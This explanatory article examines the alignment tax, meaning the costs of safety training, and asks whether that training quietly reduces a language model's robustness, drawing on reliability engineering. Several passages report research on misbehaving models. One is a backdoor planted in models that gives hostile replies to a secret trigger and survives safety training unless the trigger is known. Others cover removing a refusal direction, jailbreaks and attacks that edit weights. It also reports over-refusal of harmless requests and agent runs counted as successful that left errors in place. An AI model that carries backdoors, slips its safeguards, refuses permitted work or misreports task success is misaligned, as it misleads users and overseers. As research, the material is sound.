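# Hidden robustness losses in the alignment tax: how they could be measured and whether they are reported

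## What is the alignment tax, and what is a hidden robustness loss?

The alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Aligning a system can lower its performance, lengthen its development, or require more computing power ("compute") or money. According to the entry on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers worked out much of their vocabulary, the word "tax" can mislead because money is only part of it. Some writers say "safety tax" and mean the same thing.

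Researchers mostly measure the tax as a drop in test scores. But a system can also lose things that test scores don't measure, possibly including its ability to keep working when part of it is damaged or disturbed. Whether safety training reduces this ability in language models is an open question, with only partial evidence so far.

### Origin of the term

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano brought the phrase "alignment tax" into use in August 2019, in a talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco. According to Wiktionary, the talk is the first attested use, and Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. Someone who wants an AI that robustly tries to do what they want may have to accept a less competent one, and Christiano called the difference in competence the alignment tax.

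*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two projects racing to build an artificial general intelligence with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project takes at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He based this on analogies rather than measurement. In one of them, nobody knew in advance that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters, would be the part that failed, so nobody could have known to strengthen only the O-rings. According to the copy of the essay on the Alignment Forum, a team in that position has to overengineer everything. In this early version of the alignment tax, much of the extra time therefore goes into building spare strength,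 whereas the worry about a hidden robustness loss is that a safety measure might reduce it.

If there is no alignment tax, an aligned system gives up nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other extreme, *What is an alignment tax* describes a prohibitive tax, where an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite compute or be useless. Developers would then have to choose between an unaligned system and no system. According to LessWrong's entry, the actual tax probably lies between these extremes. The tax can also be negative on some tests, since alignment training sometimes raises scores.

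Christiano proposed two responses to the alignment tax. One is to pay the tax, which requires willing companies and governments; the EA Forum entry on the term adds that this could mean persuading individual actors or helping groups to coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Hidden losses make both responses harder, because nobody can agree to accept a loss that has not been measured, and a training method that seems to reduce the tax may only have moved it to something the tests do not cover.

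Christiano's tax may not include robustness. Commenting on *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's 2019 post of the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah said that the scheme attaches the tax to alignment and not to competence, and agreed with that choice. Shah reasoned that a powerful AI with the right motivation would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so the robustness of its capabilities would matter less. That is a fair reason to worry less about the hidden loss, but it assumes that the checking itself survives a disturbance, and the components that produce a language model's cautious behaviour can break like any others. Shah also noted that alignment may still need techniques such as verification and adversarial training to make it robust. In any case, if safety training causes a loss of robustness, the general definition of the tax covers that loss as an extra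 cost of the aligned system.

### From a general cost to a test score

Later writers tied the term more closely to measured performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who helped to align OpenAI's early instruction-following models, split the tax into three parts: lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and delayed deployment. Leike explained that companies care most about performance because customers can easily switch suppliers, so in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. But customers respond only to losses they can see. If a company's model became more fragile while its scores stayed the same, the company would lose no customers over it until the model failed.

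Recent papers still measure much the same things. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the safety tax by how complicated a technique is to implement and how much it reduces general capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against assuming that safety training must make a model less useful, and recommends measuring safety, fit with people's preferences and usefulness together. None of these three measures what happens when a component fails. Young wrote in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (2026) that nobody had yet formally characterised the tax. Safety training moves a model's internal representations in some direction, and Young defines the tax geometrically, by how much of that direction lies within the space the model uses for its capabilities.

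An older essay, *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, describes the omission more directly. People care about the probability of failure as well as the losses they can see. If a system works 99% of the time and fails badly the other 1%, its owners need a way to handle those failures. If they go without one and get lucky, that does not prove they were right to do so.

### How developers build and test a language model

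A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. A base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, because it continues the user's text instead of answering.

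Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning) and then adjust it towards the answers that human or automated judges prefer (preference training). *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the aim as making outputs "helpful, honest, and harmless". Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful or unwanted behaviour, for example by teaching the model to refuse to help with an act of violence. In practice, it is hard to separate from the rest of post-training, because a single set of preference data can reward both helpful answers and refusals.

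To see what training has done to a model's abilities, developers run capability benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking them, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

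Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ denotes the weights of the pretrained model (the numbers that training adjusts), $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after safety alignment, and $\Phi$ the score on a set of general benchmarks. The formula measures the visible tax, the part of the alignment tax that appears as lower benchmark scores. Sun and colleagues include AdvGLUE, a benchmark whose questions contain deliberately altered wording, but the network that answers them is undamaged.

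Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Neurons are simpler units that each compute a single number from the stream and add a fixed pattern to it in proportion to that number. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

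Ablation means disabling one of these components and observing what changes. A researcher can set the component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many texts, or swap in its value from a different text. Gentler versions disable only part of what a component does. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, ablated attention heads by making them spread their attention evenly over all the text so far. The heads still ran, but they could no longer select what to attend to.

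### The spare hydraulic line

Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic lines, either of which can move its control surfaces alone. If the spare line lost its fluid and no cockpit gauge showed it, a test pilot could fly the aircraft for a month and record the same speed, handling and fuel use as before. If mechanics had removed the spare line altogether, the aircraft would be lighter and might use slightly less fuel. In either case, the pilot would have no working controls if the main line burst.

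Reliability engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. A fault is a defect or disturbance in a system, such as the empty spare line or the burst main one. A failure is an outcome that falls short of what was required, here the loss of control. The empty spare line caused no failure by itself, but it removed the redundancy, the second way of doing the job. That reduced the aircraft's robustness margin, the amount of disturbance it can absorb before it fails. A test flight without a further fault would not reveal this reduction. Someone has to inspect the spare line, or shut off the main one while the aircraft is on the ground. Deliberately introducing faults to learn how often failure follows is called fault injection.

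In a language model, a fault might be a disabled component, a rounding error in the weights or a corrupted input. A failure is an output that does not meet the requirements. A model can fail without a fault, as when an intact network gets a sum wrong. Ordinary benchmarks count this kind of failure.

A hidden robustness loss is a fall in the robustness margin that leaves scores on undisturbed benchmarks unchanged. Matched checkpoints are saved versions of one model that differ only in whether they received the safety training under study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two matched checkpoints both score 80 on a benchmark. When a researcher disables the same attention head in each, the version without safety training falls to 76 and the safety-trained version falls to 65. The visible tax is zero, but the safety-trained version loses 11 points more when the head is disabled. Its later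 components might compensate less than before, or safety training might have made that head more important, and this test alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

When researchers ablate a component of a language model, later components often change their contribution, and the output partly recovers. This is called self-repair, and the self-repair margin is the share of the robustness margin that it provides. The more specific hypothesis is that safety training reduces the self-repair margin without lowering benchmark scores.

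A hidden robustness loss is worth taking seriously even before looking at any direct test. Sun and colleagues argue that safety updates can overlap with the directions in the weights that support older abilities, and that this interference explains part of the visible tax. They protect those abilities by measuring them on an intact network, which could miss a component that matters mostly after another one fails. However, on what *EvalSafetyGap* calls the shallow alignment hypothesis, some post-training changes refusals and response style much more readily than deeper mechanisms. If safety training is that shallow, it may leave most self-repair intact. *EvalSafetyGap* finds the evidence compatible with this hypothesis for selected models and settings, which is too little to settle the question.

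The aircraft analogy is also imperfect because the aircraft's designers fitted the second line as a spare, whereas nobody designed spares into a language model. Researchers disagree about what the apparent compensation is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it is already operating before any damage.

### Self-repair, error recovery and resistance to attack

Self-repair happens inside the network while it computes a single token. A user cannot see it in the output, unlike a written correction such as "wait, that is wrong". Researchers detect it by ablating a component and comparing the resulting damage with what the component contributed beforehand.

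Error recovery is when a model notices and corrects its own mistake in its text or actions. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested it on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They collected 129 real errors from agents' attempts, restored the exact situation just after each error, and had other agents carry on from there. Across 12 models, the best completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with the researchers' guidance on the repair. The networks were undamaged, so this did not test self-repair, and a model can be good at either one and poor at the other. Success scores can mislead, which matters for measuring self-repair too. In one of the study's test environments, 40 of the 84 runs that counted as successful had left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

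Resistance to attack is also different from tolerance of internal damage. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes safety alignment as shaping a model so that it refuses or redirects unsafe requests, and notes that training may not keep pace with new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply anyway. A jailbreak can succeed on an undamaged network because the attacker has found wording that the safety training did not cover. So a model that resists malicious prompts well may still perform badly when an attention head is damaged. The two problems overlap when an attacker can edit the weights and disable the components that produce refusals.

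A network that still answers correctly when its input is corrupted, such as by a garbled sentence, has tolerated a fault, so this ability is part of its robustness margin. It is not self-repair in the sense used here, because no component was disabled.

Three questions matter in deciding whether to worry about such a loss. First, does safety training reduce the robustness margin, and self-repair in particular, when matched checkpoints are tested with the same faults? Second, if it does, how many extra failures would result, or how much spending would it take to bring the probability of failure back down? Even a large loss of margin could matter little if the relevant faults hardly ever occur in deployed models. Third, do the companies that train these models report such losses, and does anyone require them to?

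## What do present measures of the alignment tax count, and what do they miss?

Most published figures for the alignment tax are a model's benchmark score before safety training minus its score afterwards. Researchers have to choose which checkpoint counts as "before" and which benchmarks make up the score. Either choice can change the size of the tax, and sometimes its sign.

### The checkpoint and the benchmarks

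Sun and colleagues' formula starts from the pretrained model, but their experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, open models that Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained. They gave each model a further round of safety training on 10,000 examples. Anything the models had lost in the companies' own post-training lowers the scores both before and after this round, so subtracting one from the other leaves it out.

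Starting from the base model would include those losses, but the gain from instruction tuning could hide a loss from safety training. Base models follow instructions badly, so post-training would probably raise their scores on many tests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, rejected base models as a comparison because these models often fail to produce coherent dialogue. A model trained to be helpful but never trained on safety would be a better baseline, but developers don't release such versions.

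The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate safe example answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. They repeated the training with several methods meant to reduce the tax. The table gives some of their scores. StrongREJECT tests whether a model resists harmful requests, and a higher score is safer. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AdvGLUE is the benchmark with altered wording. The last column is the plain average of these three capability tests and three others.

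| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval | AdvGLUE | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra safety training | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 | 56.9 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 95.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 66.9 | 51.8 |
| Same, averaging old and new weights | 73.4 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 72.3 | 54.5 |
| Same, mixing in general data | 73.2 | 70.9 | 56.9 | 74.9 | 54.1 |
| Same, training only a small add-on (LoRA) | 100.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 | 63.2 | 42.9 |
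| Same, with orthogonal projection | 97.1 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 55.0 |

After the basic safety training, Qwen scored 1.4 points lower on MMLU and 12.4 points lower on IFEval. A developer who ran only MMLU would have measured almost no alignment tax. Llama scored 24 points lower on IFEval after the same training but 4 points higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so its tax on GPQA was negative.

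### Published sizes of the visible tax

In the first well-known measurement, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, had lowered their InstructGPT models' scores on some public language benchmarks. They recovered much of the loss by mixing updates on the original pretraining data into the new training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites another experiment in which the same kind of training lowered scores for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised them for models with 13 and 52 billion. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the tax behaves like forgetting, and that averaging a model's weights from before and after training reduces it.

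The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety alignment made these models reason worse, and called this loss the safety tax. They used the term only for lost reasoning ability, a narrower sense than most writers give it.

Sun and colleagues' own method tries to prevent the forgetting during training. At each step, ordinary training moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on safety examples. This direction comes from the gradient, $g_{\text{safe}}$. The researchers also compute gradients on small sets of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. If $g_{\text{ref}}$ is one of these, a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the error on that data by roughly

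$$\langle g_{\text{ref}}, \Delta\theta \rangle$$

This product is zero when the change is at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$. So they subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general-data gradients:

$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U(U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}})$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-data gradients. The model then learns from what remains. The guarantee is approximate and covers only the data that the researchers chose. In a test with DPO, Qwen correctly answered 1.9% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when the researchers used helpfulness data alone, and 3.4% when they added truthfulness data.

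The projection reduced Qwen's average loss across the six tests from 5.1 points to 1.9, and Llama's from 6.3 to 1.4. However, Qwen did slightly worse on MMLU with the projection than without it. The projection also increased the time for supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so part of the tax moved from test scores to computing time. Mixing in general data took even longer, at just over four hours.

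Sun and colleagues' headline result is that the projection raised Qwen's "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7%. This is the average percentage change on ten tests, four of them safety tests, so a small change in a very low score can shift it a lot. About 86% of the improvement comes from SimpleQA, where Qwen's share of correct answers rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, still below the 3.3% it started with. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

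Some alignment methods have a small measured tax on average. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the pretraining text. This is not safety training in the sense used here, because it happens before post-training, but the researchers measured its tax in the same way. After identical post-training, models trained with the added documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven benchmarks than those trained without them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, they made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the models without the documents. Some benchmark scores fell much more than the average. In the version that saw the documents throughout pretraining, the score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions,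 fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, so they could not tell how much of this was chance.

All these figures come from models much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Early results suggest that larger models might have a smaller alignment tax, but those results cover only a few model sizes.

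### Comparing costs at the same level of safety

Two of the methods in the table appear to have a lower alignment tax partly because they improved safety less. Averaging the weights cut Qwen's average loss from 5.1 points to 2.4, but its StrongREJECT score dropped from 95.5 to 73.4. Mixing in general data had a similar effect. LoRA reached a perfect StrongREJECT score but lost 14 points of capability. The losses alone don't show which of these methods is most efficient, because each improved safety by a different amount.

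Canale proposes setting a safety target before measuring the alignment tax. A researcher picks a risk, a test for it and the highest failure rate they will accept, then trains each model until it meets that target. A model could meet the target by refusing every request, so Canale also limits how often it may refuse harmless ones. The tax, which can be negative, is measured as either the capability lost on a fixed set of benchmarks or the computing power that would have produced the same amount of capability.

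Canale expects the cost of reaching a target to follow a power law:

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

$B_r$ is the cost for risk $r$, $N$ is the model size, and $a_r$ and $\alpha_r$ are numbers to estimate from experiments. If a developer's budget grows in proportion to model size, safety takes a shrinking share of it when the exponent $\alpha_r$ is below 1 and a growing share when it is above 1.

So far Canale has measured the training effort needed to reach a target, not the capability lost. Canale preregistered both studies, publishing the method of analysis before seeing the results. The first reanalysed public data on Pythia, a family of small open models, which other researchers had trained as text classifiers such as spam filters and then hardened against attacks. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. The computing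 power needed grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), but fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. None of the models trained against a weaker attack reached the target. The usual subtraction would still have given those models a tax, perhaps a small one, although their training had failed to make them safe enough.

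The second study used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and counted the training examples each one needed to meet the target. MMLU scores again had to stay within 2 points. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size (exponent −0.05), while the compute for risky dispositions, such as a stated wish for power, grew as $N^{0.48}$. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever view the user has expressed, the estimated exponent of 0.89 was too uncertain to classify. The smallest model met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions, because it lost too much capability.

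The result for false answers is weaker than it looks, because larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with and so needed a smaller reduction to reach the fixed target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with a wide interval that included 1. A fixed target allows a fair comparison of two training methods on the same model, but it is harder to compare models with different starting rates.

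The amount of safety training needed also depends on what the developer knows. Canale trained a backdoor into five of the models, so that they gave a hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size, but when it didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

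### Harmless requests that look dangerous

A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process has over-refused, because the user only wants to stop a computer program. Such refusals are part of the alignment tax, but capability benchmarks seldom detect them because exam questions and arithmetic problems give a model no reason to refuse. Yoon and colleagues argue that the usual practice of testing safety on dangerous prompts and usefulness on ordinary ones therefore misses the usefulness lost to the safety behaviour itself. It does detect side effects of the training, such as forgotten knowledge.

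Yoon and colleagues tested four open models on 300 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared each model with a copy altered to remove the internal direction that drives refusals, and used GPT-5-mini to judge which of the two answers was more helpful. They define the safety cost as the rate at which the altered copy won.

The alignment tax averaged 19 points higher in the other five languages than in English for Google's Gemma-3, and 11 points higher for Qwen2.5. On ordinary prompts, the gap shrank to 6 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of it appeared only when a prompt touched on something sensitive. The higher tax did not give speakers of other languages more protection. Safety alignment reduced Gemma-3's unsafe answers on a separate test by 78 percentage points in English and 77 in Chinese, but the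 tax was 17.5% in English and 33.6% in Chinese.

Refusals explain only part of the gap between languages. On the hardest prompts, differences in the alignment tax closely followed differences in refusal rates. On the other two sets, the aligned models refused only slightly more often than the altered copies, yet the gap remained. When both versions answered, the judge mostly based its preference on how practical and complete the answers were. Longer answers account for some of the gap, but 69% of it remained for Gemma-3 and 73% for Qwen2.5 in comparisons limited to answers of similar length.

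Yoon and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax is consistently higher for people who use languages other than English, but their results don't show this for every model. Llama-3.3 showed almost no average difference, and Qwen3's tax was 10 points lower outside English. They suggest that Qwen3's safety behaviour does not activate in other languages. Their own safety test gives this little support, because alignment reduced unsafe answers nearly as much in four of the five languages as in English.

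The word "cost" can also mislead, because a rate of 50% would mean no preference, and at 17.5% the judge usually preferred the aligned Gemma-3. Removing the refusal direction may have damaged the altered copy, which also scored slightly lower on ordinary benchmarks. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

To avoid this problem, Yoon and colleagues also trained two matched checkpoints from Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained both on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, mixing in another 20,000 ordinary examples for one and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. In English, the judge preferred the checkpoint without safety training 57.9% of the time, which is a real alignment tax on these prompts. In the other languages, it preferred that checkpoint only 41.6% of the time on average, the same reversal as in the released Qwen3 model.

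### Answers that stop varying

Other losses become visible only when a researcher asks a model the same question several times. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B answer 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, ten times each with some randomness. Liu then grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring characters and merged groups that had a member in common. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1.0% of the questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

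This matters because one common way to detect a guess is to ask again. If a model gives a different answer each time, it probably does not know. Researchers turn this into a number called semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. The entropy is about 2.3 when ten answers all differ and zero when they all match, whether they are right or wrong. The measure therefore cannot distinguish knowledge from confident error when all the answers match.

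Liu tested this on 790 benchmark questions. For 40% of them, the answers all fell into a single group. On those questions, semantic entropy was no better than chance at telling wrong answers from right ones, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's uncertainty about each next token, which can be measured from only one answer, scored 0.60, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on.

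An ordinary benchmark would miss this change, since it usually scores one answer per question. But consistency isn't always a loss. When asked ten times about swallowing watermelon seeds, Qwen correctly answered each time that they pass through harmlessly. Consistency does harm when the model repeats a mistake and the user takes the agreement among its answers as a sign that they are right.

The effect was much smaller in other models. A single group appeared on 5.5% of questions for the post-trained LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Liu also followed two model families through successive stages of training. In Zephyr, the rate rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In Tulu-3, it was 0%, 0% and 0.5% at the same stages. The length of the answers may also matter. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 32% to 8% when Liu let the answers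 run to 200 tokens instead of 40. But Liu also reports a rate of 33.5% for 200-token answers on a set of 200 questions.

None of these comparisons isolates safety training. The two versions of Qwen3-14B differ in all of their post-training, and Zephyr's DPO stage used general preference data. The results show that post-training can remove a useful property without lowering benchmark scores, but not whether safety training does so.

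### Tests on undisturbed models

To detect a hidden robustness loss, a study must test two matched checkpoints, each intact and with the same fault, which gives four scores. None of these studies provides all four. Canale's method of measuring at a fixed safety level would not supply the missing scores, because it still compares the capabilities of intact models.

Among the capability benchmarks, AdvGLUE comes closest to measuring robustness, since its altered wording counts as a disturbance. Qwen's score on it fell by 10.6 points after Sun and colleagues' safety training. The model may have become less tolerant of odd wording or worse at the underlying tasks. The score cannot distinguish between the two because their suite does not include the same questions with normal wording. AdvGLUE also tests only the model's response to its input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning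 with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats robustness mainly as resistance to hostile changes in the input, which leaves out damage inside the network.

Liu's experiment incidentally introduced a fault inside the network. To run the models on a desktop computer, Liu stored each weight in only 4 bits, which causes rounding errors. Liu tested both versions of Qwen3-14B only with these errors. A separate check compared 4-bit with 8-bit weights, but only for the post-trained Mistral-7B and on 30 questions, so it cannot show whether post-training changed the model's tolerance of rounding.

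Yoon and colleagues' matched checkpoints would have suited such a test better, since they differ only in that one had 20,000 safety examples in place of ordinary ones. The researchers tested both without disabling any attention heads. Repeating the tests with the same heads disabled in each would have supplied the two missing scores.

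## How do engineers weigh the cost of redundancy against the chance of failure?

A spare part adds expense, weight or bulk once installed, but it is useful only if the original part fails. Reliability engineers estimate how likely each part is to fail, calculate how much a spare would improve the whole system's reliability, and buy the spares that help most for the money. The simplest calculations assume that parts fail independently, which is often reasonable for pumps but often wrong for computer programs.

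### Components in series and in parallel

To an engineer, reliability is the probability that something works as required for a stated period. Imagine a cooling system with three stages: a sensor that detects heat, a controller that decides when to act, and a pump that moves the coolant. Nothing gets cooled unless all three work, so the stages are in series. If the failure of one stage makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely, their failures are independent and the probabilities multiply. For $m$ stages with reliabilities $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the system's reliability is

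$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_m$$

Suppose the sensor works with probability 0.99, the controller with 0.95 and the pump with 0.90. The system then works with probability 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.846. This is lower than the pump's 0.90, the lowest of the three, and every further stage would reduce it again. A chain of a hundred stages, each working with probability 0.99, would work only 37% of the time.

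Now suppose the engineers install two pumps, either of which can move enough coolant alone. The pumps are in parallel, and the stage fails only if both of them fail. Each fails with probability 0.10, so both fail with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and the stage works with probability 0.99. For $n$ components in parallel, the general formula is one minus the product of the failure probabilities:

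$$r_{\text{parallel}} = 1 - (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n)$$

Many systems need more than one working copy of a component, but not all of them. *Optimum Allocation of Redundancy Among Subsystems Connected in Series* (Bien, 1973) gives the example of a solar panel with hundreds or thousands of cells, which supplies enough power as long as some minimum number of them work. Another example is three computers that vote on an answer, where two must be right. If each is right with probability $r$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability $3r^2 - 2r^3$. That is 0.972 when $r$ is 0.9, but when $r$ is below 0.5, the majority is less likely to be right than a single computer.

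### Dividing a target among the parts

Designers often start with a reliability target for the whole system and have to decide how reliable each part must be, which engineers call reliability allocation or apportionment. The simplest method in the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1988) gives every part the same target. If a radio system needs a reliability of 0.729 and consists of a transmitter, a receiver and a coder in series, each must reach the cube root of 0.729, which is 0.90. This method doesn't account for how hard the target is for each part to meet. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025) gives the example of smartphones, whose displays, batteries and circuit boards fail in such different ways that a shared target makes little sense.

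ARINC apportionment, developed by Aeronautical Radio, Incorporated, divides a system's permitted failure rate among its parts in proportion to their past failure rates. It assumes that each part fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that its chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$ and the rates of parts in series add up. In the handbook's example, three subsystems fail 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 times an hour, for a total of 0.008. The system must survive 20 hours with probability 0.90, which permits only $-\ln(0.90)/20$, or about 0.0053, failures an hour. The subsystems get 37.5%, 12.5% and 50% of this allowance, so each must cut its failure rate by about a third, however expensive or difficult that is.

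A US military advisory group on electronic equipment, AGREE, published a method in 1957 that also considers how complicated and how important each subsystem is. The average time that subsystem $i$ must run before failing is

$$\theta_i = \frac{N\, w_i\, t_i}{n_i\,[-\ln R^*]}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of modules in the subsystem, $N$ the number in the whole system, $t_i$ how long the subsystem must run, and $R^*$ the target for the system. The importance factor $w_i$ is the probability that the subsystem's failure brings down the system. A subsystem gets an easier target if it has more modules or if its failure matters less. In the handbook's example, a subsystem with 200 modules and an importance of 0.8 has the same target of roughly 45 hours as one with 50 modules and an importance of 0.2.

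Cruz (2016) warns in *Applicability and Limitations of Reliability Allocation Methods* that engineers who use these methods without understanding their assumptions can get unrealistic results. The 2025 review finds that the weighting methods mostly assume that parts are in series, failure rates are constant and failures are independent, and that few studies of these methods deal with redundancy. The methods also only set targets. If a part cannot meet its target, the handbook suggests better components, a simpler design or running components below their rated stress, and recommends redundancy if none of these works.

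### Where to put the spare

Choosing where to add spares is the redundancy allocation problem. It differs from reliability allocation because the engineers can change how many components the system has. Bien sets out two forms of it. In the first, the engineers have a fixed budget and want the most reliable system it can buy. If $n_i$ is the number of copies at stage $i$ and $c_i$ the cost of each, the problem is

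$$\text{maximise } R(n_1,\dots,n_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i n_i \le C_{\max}$$

In the second form, the engineers have a required reliability and want to meet it as cheaply as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i c_i n_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(n_1,\dots,n_m) \ge R_{\min}$$

The cost need not be money. On a spacecraft it may be weight, because the rocket can lift only so much.

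Suppose a spare sensor for the cooling system costs 10 units, a spare controller 4 and a spare pump 6. The table shows the effect of adding each one alone.

| Spare added | Cost | System reliability | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.846 | |
| Sensor | 10 | 0.855 | 0.0008 |
| Controller | 4 | 0.889 | 0.0106 |
| Pump | 6 | 0.931 | 0.0141 |

A second pump adds the most reliability per unit of cost, although a second controller is cheaper. A second sensor adds very little, because the first rarely fails and the pump would still be the part most likely to fail.

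In one method Bien describes, engineers keep buying whichever spare adds the most reliability per unit of cost. With 10 units to spend, they would buy a pump and then a controller, bringing the system's reliability to 0.978, the highest possible for that amount. But this rule can miss the cheapest design when spares come only in whole numbers. If the system needs a reliability of 0.88, a spare controller is enough and costs 4 units, but engineers following the rule would buy a pump for 6.

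Checking every combination takes too long in a large system. Redundancy allocation is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so engineers often settle for good approximations. *A Bi-Objective MDP Design approach to redundancy allocation with dynamic maintenance* (Fairley, Shone and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to include repairs. An operator with three copies of a component may reasonably wait until two have broken before starting repairs, so the value of a spare depends partly on the repair policy. The paper's approximate method was far faster than an exact one, and it missed one of the best trade-offs between cost and reliability in only 2 of 42 test cases.

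### The price of a little more reliability

The second form of the problem also gives a price for reliability. To find it, pretend for a moment that engineers can buy fractions of a component, and combine the cost and the requirement into one expression:

$$L = \sum_i c_i n_i - \mu\,\bigl[R(n_1,\dots,n_m) - R_{\min}\bigr]$$

The number $\mu$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. At the cheapest design that meets the requirement, a tiny change in any $n_i$ leaves $L$ the same, so for every stage that receives spares

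$$\mu = \frac{c_i}{\partial R / \partial n_i}$$

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more system reliability bought at stage $i$. If this were lower for pumps than for controllers, the engineers could spend less for the same reliability by adding slightly to the pumps and cutting slightly from the controllers. The cheapest design leaves no such saving, so the cost is the same at every stage. That common value, $\mu$, is how much more the whole system would cost if the customer raised the required reliability slightly. Economists call it a shadow price because it follows from the constraints and nobody charges it.

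When engineers add whole spares, the cost of each extra percentage point of reliability rises in jumps. The spare pump costs 6 units and adds 8.5 points, or 0.7 units per point. The spare controller then adds 4.7 points at 0.9 units each. After that, the best purchase is a third pump, which costs 6 units but adds only 0.9 of a point, or 6.8 units per point. Because the cost of a point depends on how reliable the system already is, anyone who wants to value a lost margin, in a language model or anything else, must first know how reliable the system was before the loss.

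Engineers can also buy reliability by improving a component instead of duplicating it. In *High Reliability at Minimum Cost*, Harry Jones of NASA models the cost of improvement as a power of one over the failure rate:

$$C(F) = C_0 \left(\frac{F_0}{F}\right)^{a}$$

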